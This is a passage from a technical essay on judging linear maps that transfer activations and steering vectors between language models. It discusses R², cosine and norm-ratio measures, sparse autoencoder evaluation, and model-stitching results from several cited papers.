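Rescaling makes the first map perfect. The second is an ordinary least-squares fit, so rescaling can't improve its $R^2$. The third has the right length, so all of its error is in direction. $R^2$ alone doesn't distinguish these cases. When the norm ratio and the cosine are computed from pooled deviations, they together determine $R^2$, so they can be used to check reported figures. The formula doesn't apply when papers average cosines over examples or compute them from whole activations, as they often do.

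A score averaged over tokens can also hide failures on some of them. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard sparse autoencoder with one trained on cosine. The two autoencoders explained the same overall share of variance, but the standard one failed on the tokens with the largest norms, and only 13.4% of its active features mainly encoded direction. A single dominant direction can distort the scores as well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed the direction of greatest variance before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards, which improved the reconstruction of the rest. Computing R² without that direction would be a similar precaution for a regression.

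Steering depends on particular directions, which may contribute little to the overall R². *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* found, in eighteen models, that the direction promoting the predicted next token is nearly orthogonal to the directions in which activations vary most. A map could predict activations poorly along that direction and still have a high R².

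The same map can also work for some concepts and fail for others. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took vectors that change the language a model responds in and used one map to transfer them from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one. The results fell into two clusters, with some languages transferring well and others hardly at all.

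For each concept, the experimenter should measure R² along the true displacement's direction on labelled texts, the cosine between the predicted and true displacements, and the ratio of their lengths. The component along the true direction is not enough by itself, because it is 2.7 units for both map A and map B. The experimenter needs the cosine and the length ratio to tell which map can be corrected by rescaling.

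### Fitting the map to the output

None of these measures accounts for the layers that process the vector afterwards. Research on model stitching, which joins the first half of one network to the second half of another, has tried to account for them. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined image classifiers with an affine map, which they either fitted by least squares or trained further, through the second network, to reproduce that network's outputs.

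The trained maps restored ResNet-20 almost to its original accuracy. Least squares did much worse, and at several layers the joined network's accuracy collapsed. R² had to fall as the trained maps improved, because training started from the least-squares solution, which already had the smallest squared error on the fitting data.

Csiszárik and colleagues also looked for a way to prioritise the errors that affect the output using less computation. They weighted each squared error by a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to that coordinate of the activation. Four versions of this weighting did not consistently improve on plain least squares. Giving more weight to larger activations helped in a ten-layer network. The map's output passed through a function that sets negative values to zero, so errors in low values often made no difference.

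Giving each direction a fixed weight cannot improve an unpenalised least-squares fit, which already predicts every direction as well as it can. With a ridge penalty, multiplying a direction's squared error by 4 has the same effect as dividing its penalty by 4. The larger weight would reduce shrinkage along a concept's direction, but it wouldn't add information missing from the source. The gradient weights varied between examples, so they could in principle have helped more than fixed weights.

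Training a map on the network's output has a different risk, which is that the map may lead to correct answers without predicting real activations. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, joined layers within a single image classifier and tested whether each layer's best match was itself, as it should be. Maps fitted by least squares matched every layer correctly, while maps trained on the task did so in only 64% of cases for one architecture and 24% for another. They argue that training on the task produces activations unlike any the network normally has, but which still lead to correct answers.

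Chen and colleagues chose squared error for language models because training through the later layers would take more compute. They consider it sufficient, and the GPT-2 results support this fairly well. Joining the small model's first half to the medium model's second half gave a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07, though well above the medium model's 2.77. For Gemma 2, the joined model's loss was 3.28, worse than that of either the 2-billion-parameter model (2.52) or the 9-billion-parameter model (2.36).

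Sparse autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output show the opposite pattern, with large squared errors and a low KL divergence. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors of such autoencoders in GPT-2 small and found that the output barely changed until the error reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are typically 82 apart. One variant of these autoencoders also penalises errors at later layers, to keep the model's computation closer to normal. A steering map trained on outputs could use the same penalty. It would also need testing on behaviours left out of its training, since Golkar and colleagues' molecule maps got worse on most of those left out of theirs.
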